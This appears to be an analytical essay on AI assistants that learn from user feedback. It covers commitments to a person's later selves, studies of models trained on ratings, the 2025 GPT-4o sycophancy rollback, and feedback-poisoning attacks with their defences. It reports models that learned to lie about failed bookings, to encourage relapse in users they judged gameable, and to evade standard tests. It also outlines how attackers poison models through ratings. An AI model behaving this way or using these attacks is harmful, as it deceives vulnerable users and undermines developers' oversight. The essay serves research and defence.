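Philosophers discussed cases like Alice's long before AI assistants existed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates. He has socialist ideals and wants the peasants to have the land. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He also tells her that if he loses his ideals, he wants her to regard the man who makes that request as a corrupted later self.

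Years later, his ideals have faded and he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she can reasonably believe that she made her promise to the young man and that the middle-aged man cannot release her from it. Parfit holds that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees.

The same view can also favour the later self. Parfit (1973) argued that past commitments have less hold when the psychological connections between earlier and later selves are weak. If the later Alice is almost a different person, the earlier Alice was setting a rule for someone else. But a craving for fast food is a much smaller change than losing the ideals of a lifetime. Alice is still strongly connected to her earlier self and probably remembers why she set the rule, so Parfit's argument gives an assistant little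 reason to treat her as a different person.

Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time, even if Parfit is right that no deep fact unites a person over time. A person has one body to act with, and most of what she does makes sense only as part of something longer, such as a diet, which no single meal achieves. On this view, Alice has the authority to make a plan that covers next month, and next month she has the authority to revise it. When she departs from the plan, we still need to explain whether she is revising it or merely failing to follow it.

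Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes a third approach, which is to use a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. He came to the question while deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might have favoured adoption. He proposes that someone in this position should choose as a group would, with their different selves as its members.

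The best action depends on how Bob's two selves are weighted. Suppose his original self has weight w and the conspiracy theorist has weight 1 − w. Showing conspiracy theories is then worth −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w per step, and doing nothing is worth 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100. Showing them is better whenever w is below about 0.65. With equal weights, showing them is worth 0 and doing nothing is worth −45, so a system that maximized this seemingly fair average would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To prevent this, the developer must give less weight to a self that the system would have created by manipulation, which requires already knowing what manipulation is. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans.

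Averaging has an advantage over asking people afterwards whether they approve. Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection to using that test for nudges, which are small interventions that steer someone's choice. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes a person's values, she may approve of the nudge only because her values changed. Pettigrew instead proposes checking for approval both before and after. ParetoUD extends this idea to a whole policy, with many steps and many selves.

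### Binding a later self

People have long arranged to have their later wishes overruled. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks, so he has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast. When he asks them to release him, they refuse, and the ship sails past. Engström's *Teknologi i kampen mot kortsiktighet* applies the story to voice assistants that could hold people to their earlier choices.

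The crew's refusal to untie Ulysses is easy to defend. He gave the order knowing what the song would do to him. The danger was deadly but short, and the crew could untie him once it had passed. The Russian's arrangement is harder to defend because it has no end, so it binds him even if he later finds good reasons to change his mind. But it protects the peasants as well as his younger self.

Alice's rule resembles both cases. Like Ulysses, she expected to be tempted and asked for help in advance. But she set no end date, so in duration her rule is closer to an illness that lasts for years than to Ulysses's afternoon near the rocks. The stakes are also lower, and she can always walk to a restaurant.

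To honour such a rule, an assistant has to track who can release it from a commitment, and current models do this badly even when the candidates are different people. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models that had made commitments in group chats. Qwen3.5-9B still acted on its commitment in 69% of runs after the person it had made it to directly cancelled it. A larger model from the same family never did so, but it dropped commitments 64% of the time when someone with no right to cancel them tried to, compared with 18% for the smaller model. An assistant that obeys the latest speaker would order Alice's burger without noticing that she had asked it not to.

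### What Alice's assistant can do

None of these theories settles Alice's case, but the assistant still has to reply. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist even if there is no best answer. People help friends who change their minds without any theory of changing selves, and societies make collective decisions despite proofs that no voting system is ideal.

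The comparison with friends is persuasive for a single decision about dinner, but less so for training. Unlike a friend, an optimiser does something close to trying thousands of ways of soothing Alice's worries and keeping whichever leaves her most content. It will also exploit any flaw in the compromise. So if the company also rewards the assistant for Alice's later satisfaction, an acceptable reply in the conversation isn't enough.

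The best time to resolve the conflict is when Alice sets the rule. The assistant could ask how long the rule should last, whether birthdays count, and what should happen if she asks to cancel it. She might choose a rule that lapses after three months, or one she can cancel only with a day's notice. Her answers would settle most of what the assistant would otherwise have to guess. They would also limit how much her earlier preferences can override her later ones.

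Recent clicks should not outweigh a user's firm rule, such as avoiding nuts because of an allergy, so the assistant should store the rule separately from its estimate of her tastes. *Recall Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a similar design. Its software turns the user's confirmed answers into firm constraints, keeps inferred preferences out of them, and checks proposed commitments against them before the model puts those commitments into words. This prevents the system from accidentally forgetting a rule, but does not settle when the user may change it.

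Suppose Alice set no terms and now asks for fast food. She is making two requests, to cancel the rule and to order a meal, which the assistant can treat separately. It might remind her of what she said and ask whether she wants to drop the rule or make an exception tonight. If she wants an exception, the rule should stay in place tomorrow. If she has changed her mind about the diet, the assistant should record that and stop reminding her.

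The wording of a question can influence Alice's answer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that wording affects the result. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Alice would probably answer "Shall I order it now?" differently from "Do you want to give up on your health plan?" A neutral reminder in her own words is fairer than either question.

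A delay helps distinguish a new decision from a passing urge. Kanwal and Tran describe how people commonly plan to wait for a larger reward while both options are distant, then switch to the immediate one as it gets close. Hunger has a similar effect. If cancelling the rule takes effect the next morning, Alice makes the decision when no burger is on offer. If she still wants to cancel it then, the assistant has much better evidence that she means it.

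Without her agreement in advance, though, a delay only obstructs Alice, who is an adult choosing her own dinner. If she set no terms and confirms that she wants the food, I think the assistant should order it. If she deliberately chose to require a day's notice, it should keep to that and tell her it is doing so at her request. The case for keeping to the delay is stronger when the risk is higher, the delay is shorter, or she can easily get what she wants elsewhere.

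Delays should apply only when a user wants to loosen a limit she placed on the assistant. If she wants to tighten one or withdraw a permission, the change should take effect at once. If the assistant wrongly refuses to order a burger, Alice has to walk to get one, but if it makes a payment after she has cancelled it, she may never get the money back.

It also matters whether the assistant helped change the user's preferences. If it has spent months telling Alice not to worry, her new request partly results from that reassurance. A record of what it told her would let her or a reviewer see this. The assistant's influence would be a poor reason to refuse her dinner request, but it should prompt the company to examine what it has been rewarding.

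## Models that learn to manipulate the people who rate them

Alice's assistant learned to soothe her because soothing earned more approval than honest advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far this kind of learning can go. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful answers, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage people with addictions to relapse.

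### Four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the current Llama model replied to a fresh batch of them, and another language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The Llama model trained on these with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, and the updated model started the next round. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

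| Setting | The user's situation | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a table, ticket, room or flight, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
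| Advice | Is unsure about a risky act, such as skipping medication | Having taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from giving some bad advice and tending to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the share of harmful replies to users who rewarded them reached 100%. The measured share was lower for topics such as overspending, partly because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, often did not count encouragement to spend as harm.

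One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for more. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep the inventory looking right. Another user, an organ transplant recipient, wanted a break from his anti-rejection drugs, and the model assured him that one missed dose would hardly matter. When a restaurant's reservation system was down, the model told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

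Williams and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the feedback. KTO does not seem to be the cause, since a simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. They expect stronger training methods to find such strategies more effectively.

### Why 2% of users is enough

Few real people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the model endorsed a harmful urge, and the rest preferred honest support. Before replying, the model saw notes on the user, including character traits that hinted at which group the user belonged to. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them harmfully but behaved appropriately with the rest.

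Mateo, a restaurant owner, asked for help because he kept shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the trained model offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they said he believed the chatbot was infallible, the same model told him to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

A simple example shows why the majority's good ratings don't prevent this. Suppose users give these ratings:

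| | Harmful reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user | 8 | 4 |
| Any other user | 2 | 8 |

With 2% of users gameable, a model that is honest with everyone earns 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92 on average, while one that is harmful to everyone earns 2.12. A model that had to treat all users alike would therefore learn to be honest. But a model that can tell the groups apart earns 8.00 by being harmful to the gameable users and honest with the other 98%, and it loses no reward by being honest with them.

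In general, the average reward is:

J = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a π(a | s) R(s, a)

Here s is the model's full input, including notes about the user, and P(s) is how often that input occurs. The policy π can differ for each s, so the best reply to one kind of user doesn't depend on how other kinds rate replies. If gameable users are rare, P(s) is small and the model has fewer examples to learn from, but the same reply still gets the highest reward. A real network uses the same weights for everyone, so training on the majority's ratings could in principle also keep the model from manipulating the minority, but it didn't in this experiment.

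Averaging does protect people when the model can't tell which users are gameable. In the example above, if the model's evidence gives a user probability q of being gameable, a harmful reply earns 2 + 6q on average and an honest one earns 8 − 4q. The harmful reply earns more only when q exceeds 0.6. Without any cues, q is 0.02, so the honest reply earns 7.92 on average and the harmful one earns 2.12.

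A model can learn to target gameable users from cues unrelated to vulnerability. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable. In one experiment, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and learned faster than when the notes described gullible characters. It also learned without notes, from differences in the users' first messages. When both groups started identically, it could use only their responses during the conversation, and it made more mistakes. In that case, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

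This matters for any product that combines shared weights with personal notes, as the hypothetical assistant does. The model can learn from one person's ratings how to treat someone else with similar notes. Joel has opted out of training, so the model doesn't learn from his ratings, but he could still receive manipulative answers that other people's ratings reinforced.

### Two mitigations

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety examples to every round of training, taken from two public datasets that teach models to prefer harmless answers. This did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

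They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. Because it was outside the conversation, it could flag plainly bad behaviour that the user had liked, such as a chatbot recommending heroin. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ideas did not add up when they were combined.

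In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. This is probably because users gave slightly higher ratings to slightly more indulgent replies, and the model learned to become even more indulgent. If so, a developer can't make feedback safe just by deleting the worst examples.

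In booking and advice, the judge missed many of the harmful conversations. For booking, Williams and colleagues had shown the judge the failed tool calls and told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The booking system had failed, but the model did not say so. It agreed that the subtitles might be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying tickets.

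This is arguably worse for the developer, because a user who has no ticket will eventually discover the lie, but one who has decided to stay at home may never complain. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll (2024) compares the process to whack-a-mole. Each detector removes one form of manipulation, but the incentive remains and can produce a subtler form.

### Why standard tests missed it

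Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how far a model's quiz answers shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how far its comments on a piece of work change with what the user says about the work, such as that they wrote it. The toxicity test measures the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

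| Model | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

On the test prompts, the model that targeted 2% of users and the one that lied about bookings looked as good as the original, and the one that nudged people into risky acts looked better. The prompts contain no notes about a trusting user and no failed booking, so they don't trigger what the models had learned. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, although here nobody had planted it.

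The test results were most misleading when safety training was added. The training more than halved two of the scores but left the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations largely unchanged. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

Some of the behaviour carried over to other settings. For example, the model trained on advice also lied consistently about bookings, which it had never been trained to do. Training also never used the same opening twice, so the problem was not that the models had memorised a few situations.

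Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues prompted trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. Some of it was openly strategic. When a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days was tempted to take some to stay awake at work, the reasoning included a plan to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. More often, the reasoning presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Training had not involved any written reasoning, yet it had distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned high ratings. These examples are weak evidence about the models' motives, because they came from an unusually forceful prompt and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But they suggest that a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would miss many cases.

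### How far the results apply

The raters were language models following instructions. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who took the risk always enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The simulated gameable users in therapy talk rewarded harmful validation because the researchers had instructed them to. The experiments therefore show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real users give it or how clearly those users differ from everyone else.

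The main model was also small, and it dates from 2024. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not peculiar to Llama. But independent replications on newer models still seem to be lacking. A more capable model might resist this training better, or might be better at spotting vulnerable users, and the experiments don't show which. They also provide little evidence about manipulation over long conversations, because training on up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two.

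Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead evaluators on factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators should be harder to manipulate than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular evaluator and can learn only tricks that work on most evaluators.

Meta's work on "Love" reactions offers a milder example from a real product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the original chatbot included "bye" in 0.72% of its messages, compared with 2% after moderate optimisation for Love reactions and 2.8% after aggressive optimisation. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Nobody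 was harmed, but the model exploited a pattern in how people react without serving them better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

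OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

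Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's advantage is:

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Honesty earns more reward than flattery as long as w is below one third. The ratings would seem harmless at a weight of 0.2, and so would another change that shifted the balance by the same amount. Together, they could raise w to 0.4, and training would then favour flattery. These numbers are invented, but they show how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination.

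OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

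The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it mostly measured again whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well. The warning came from expert testers, whose judgement did not depend on users' approval.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release even when A/B results are good, add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to give long-term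 satisfaction much more weight in training. That could reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but as the example of Alice shows, a model can also raise someone's long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies them.

The incident is the best public evidence that user ratings can push a widely used model towards sycophancy, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its early assessment was that ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. The incident was also easier to catch than the behaviour in the 2% experiment, because the flattery was widespread and people noticed it within days. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of ChatGPT's users at that time would have affected 10 million people, but most users and testers would have seen nothing unusual, and the average ratings would have looked normal.

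### Sycophancy from memory

OpenAI also said that users' saved memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments found such an effect in several models. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from each student's conversations. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not indicate that the person asking had done anything wrong.

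Adding a memory profile, a short summary of the user, raised this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but giving it the conversations themselves made it 25% more sycophantic. Neither the profile nor the conversations made a significant difference to GPT-5.1.

Personal information explains only part of the increase in sycophancy. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more sycophantic, and Gemini 9% more, after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user. For these models, some of the effect seems to come from having any long conversation in the context.

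Jain and colleagues also studied whether explanations of political topics reflected the user's own views. The explanations did so more strongly only when the model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least fairly well for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 did for 45%. In those cases, participants rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale. Some people may want this, so whether it counts as sycophancy or good personalisation depends on what they are asking for.

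*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models on questions with correct answers, which make it easier to tell when agreeing with the user is a mistake. Its simulated users expressed a misconception in conversation and later asked about the same subject. Across three memory systems and five models, using memory produced more sycophancy than giving the model the chat history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. This may be because an extracted memory can record the user's belief without the assistant's correction.

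None of these models' weights changed during the experiments, so the extra sycophancy came from the text in their context. Deleting or rewriting a note should therefore help, but it would not help with a habit that training has put into the weights. Notes and training can also reinforce each other, because if a company trains a model on ratings while the notes are visible, as in the therapy experiment, the model can learn which notes predict that flattery will succeed.

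### Changing what the model can exploit

GPT-5.1's results suggest that a model can use memory without becoming more sycophantic, but Jain and colleagues did not test what made it different. The two remedies that Williams and colleagues measured helped only partly at best, and neither removed the model's incentive to manipulate users.

Hiding the notes during training would remove only one set of cues, because the model also learned to recognise gameable users from their messages. An audience member at Carroll's talk asked about training a separate model to identify these users so that the developer could leave out their ratings. Carroll thought the idea was interesting but had not tried it. This filtering would require the developer to label some of its customers as easy to manipulate, and would discard their legitimate complaints.

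Carroll adds that a developer can't hide weaknesses that everyone shares, such as not being able to see whether a booking went through. In these cases, it may be better to change what the user sees. If the app displayed the restaurant's confirmation or the error next to the assistant's reply, a false claim of success would no longer earn a good rating. The company could also ask for the rating after the dinner. Both ideas still need testing, and neither would help with therapy talk, where the gameable user can see what the model is recommending and likes it.

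For those users, a developer can at least test for unequal treatment by sending the same message with different notes attached, as in Mateo's case. If the model gives sound advice when the notes describe Mateo as independent and dangerous advice when they describe him as trusting, the comparison shows a difference that an average over all users would hide. The test works only if the developer includes the right cue, and few would think to check whether a model treats people who like red differently.

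## Users who manipulate the feedback

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a good-natured young American. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account began within hours to parrot racist and political remarks and then to compose its own. Microsoft shut Tay down and apologised, and a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users".

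The public record doesn't show how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as proof that users can corrupt a system that learns from them. Tay could repeat a message on request without learning anything from it. Microsoft never published a technical account of how Tay produced the remarks it composed itself. Users may have changed its weights or a store of phrases it drew on, or Tay may only have been continuing each hostile conversation. In that last case, one user's abuse would not have affected what Tay said to anyone else.

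### Changing a shared model with ratings alone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested feedback poisoning under controlled conditions in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker, like any user of a chat assistant, can choose what to ask and how to rate the reply, but can't write the reply. The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce a false statement some of the time, rate it up when it appears, and rate the true answer down. If the attacker's questions resemble the ones other people ask, the model can learn to give those people the false statement too.

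A simplified calculation shows why the attack works best when the model already gives the false answer some of the time. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the true one otherwise. An upvote on the false answer raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so it has little effect if the model almost always gives that answer already. The attacker can upvote the false answer in only a fraction p of attempts, so they rarely get the chance if the model almost never gives it. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

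Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. They used KTO, a training method that learns from ratings of individual answers. The attacker supplied 10% of the rated answers, and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. In separate experiments, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skips a security check when it connects to a website.

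| What the attacker taught | False or unsafe option chosen in multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | Back to the original answer |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Back to the original answer |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% insecure |

For comparison, an attacker who could write the training examples directly got the model to choose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and to state it in 93% of open-ended answers.

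Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model with no idea of the answer would pick the false one half the time. The rise in false answers from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model no longer favoured the true answer, but not that it had learned the false one. Adding the target question to the attacker's prompt brought the rate to 65%, which is a modest lean towards the false answer and a weaker result than the one for financial news.

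The attack mostly failed to plant false facts in open-ended answers, which are what a user would actually see. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to its original answers even when up to 40% of the examples were poisoned. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to teach, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. By the same logic, Viktor would struggle to make the assistant volunteer the name of a product that did not appear in its earlier training data. He might do better if his supplement contains a well-known herb that the assistant already mentions for migraines, because his ratings would then only have to make an existing answer more common and more confident.

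The attack often succeeded even when most of the feedback was honest. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. If so, the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. But the researchers tested no share lower than one in a hundred, and a company that trains on millions of ratings would dilute the same 100 examples far more.

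A general knowledge test did not reveal the manipulation, as the model scored 63.2% before training and around 60% afterwards. *SAFER* (2025) describes a similar result for reward models. Reversing up to 5% of the labels at random barely changed the models, but reversing labels chosen for their relevance to safety substantially damaged their judgement of safety without affecting their judgement of ordinary chat.

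These results may not apply to commercial systems, because the models tested were small and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. The effect also depends on the training method. Hillel and colleagues call the effect of the same attack under DPO comparable, but their figures are much lower, about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. The experiments do show that ratings can change more than a model's tone. Users can also reward bad behavior without an organized campaign. Liu and colleagues found a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for harmful answers after getting past its safety training.

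### Limiting each account's influence

If the number of poisoned ratings matters most, one defence is to limit how many each person can supply. With a cap of five ratings per account in each round of training, an attacker who needs 250 ratings in one round has to run 50 accounts.

This stops a lone troublemaker but not someone who can spend a little money. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which studies manipulation of Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, puts the price of a fake account at about $3 and a vote at 5 cents. At those prices, Viktor's 50 accounts and 250 ratings would cost him $162.50.

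Choosing the raters at random is a stronger measure. If the company invites 1% of accounts to rate answers and ignores everyone else, Viktor needs about 5,000 accounts, at a cost of about $15,000, to get 50 invitations. However, the company also loses 99% of its honest ratings. Kuaishou's satisfaction questionnaire gives some of this protection as a side effect, because few viewers see it.

Another approach gives new accounts little weight until they have earned trust. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proves that this bounds the influence each fake identity can add, but acknowledges that enough of them can still outweigh established contributors, and that patient attackers can wait until their accounts are trusted. The approach also delays the effect of useful reports from newcomers. Privacy methods that limit how much any one person's data can change a model would restrict poisoning in a similar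 way.

Researchers have tested such defences on real voting data from public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated, from an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no defences. Logins, rate limits and bot checks make manipulation considerably harder. Filtering out suspicious votes helped less. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), the best rigging strategies still moved a model up more than six places after filtering. These studies examined only rankings, and how well account limits protect a model that trains on the ratings remains untested.

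### Discarding or discounting suspicious ratings

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* depends on messages that give the model the false statement. A developer could therefore drop any rating on an answer whose main claim came from the user's message. Nobody seems to have tested this on a language model, and it would discard a lot of honest feedback, because people often ask assistants to translate, summarise or edit text they supply. An attacker could also spread the statement over several messages or plant it in the assistant's memory. The filter would also miss Viktor's ratings whenever the assistant overpraises his herb without prompting.

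Robust training methods instead try to reduce the effect of labels that don't fit the rest. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own correction term δ. If a user prefers answer A to answer B, the model of that choice is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r_A − r_B + δ )

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the training loss includes a penalty of λ for each unit of δ. When a label contradicts everything else the model has learned, fitting the label with a large δ can add less to the loss than changing the rewards would.

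In ordinary training, a label that favors A over B pulls the two rewards apart with a force of 1 − σ(r_A − r_B). If the model rates A four points below B and a user prefers A, that force is 0.98. The formula implies that the correction term limits the force to λ, so with λ = 0.6 the same label pulls with a force of 0.6. But if the model rates A and B equally, the force is 0.5 with or without the correction. The correction therefore wouldn't weaken an attack that uses questions on which the model rates both answers equally, which Hillel and colleagues recommend choosing for other reasons.

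Bukharin and colleagues tested their method on a language model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. Trained with DPO on a public dialogue dataset, the model beat its starting version in 59.9% of comparisons, and adding the correction terms raised this to 64.1%. The method treated 1.2% of the labels in that dataset as outliers, and 10.8% in a dataset of summaries. It also beat DPO when the researchers reversed labels at random, but random errors are much easier to handle than an attack because they tend to cancel. The same limit applies to *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), in which two reward models check each other's choice of training data. This approach gained up to 9.9 points on a reward model benchmark with 40% noise.

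In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study deliberate reversals of preference labels, which record which of two answers a user preferred. In the simple models they analyse, reversing a label changes the training step by a fixed amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. A developer can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each comparison could do, and remove the K most dangerous ones without knowing which labels were reversed.

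They tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, 30% of them reversed, and measured how far the trained model ended up from one trained on clean data. Against an attacker who reversed the most dangerous comparisons, removal cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker pursuing a particular goal, the gain was only 9.3% over a version that had the same penalty on large changes but kept all the data. The defender has to set K at least as high as the true number of false labels, and setting it higher discards more honest comparisons. When the attack is small, the defence can do more harm than the attack. The main experiments used simple models of text features, with only preliminary tests on small neural networks, so the results are weak evidence about full language models.

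*Best-of-Venom* (2024) found detection ineffective against poisoned preferences, which look much like ordinary ones. Keeping the reward model's training data separate from the language model's did reduce the attack's effect.

### Guarantees from online learning theory

Online learning theory can limit the damage from any attack of a given size, which filters don't do. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies a version of the bandit problem motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. Most feedback is honest, but in each round an attacker may alter it. The total alteration, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's reward in that round.

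Standard methods do badly here because they rule out options early. One such method tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse. Suppose users accept answer A 80% of the time and answer B 60% of the time, and the system compares them after 100 trials of each. If an attacker turns A's roughly 80 acceptances into rejections, A appears to be almost never accepted, so the system drops it. Those 80 or so false ratings lead to a loss of about 200,000 acceptances over the next million rounds.

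Lykouris and colleagues propose running several learners side by side, some fast and some slow, and assigning each round to one of them at random. A slow learner that receives 1% of the rounds also receives about 1% of the false ratings, or roughly one of the 80. It therefore reaches the right conclusion, though it takes about 100 times as long, and can then overrule the faster learners. The losses grow in proportion to C, and the system doesn't need to know C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that this proportional growth is unavoidable for any method that performs as well as possible when all the feedback is honest.

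*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved the original method's worst-case regret bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound over T rounds with K options fell from K^1.5 · C · √T to √(KT) + KC. With two options, a million rounds and 1,000 false ratings (C = 1,000), the original bound is 2.8 million, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of rounds. The new bound is about 3,400.

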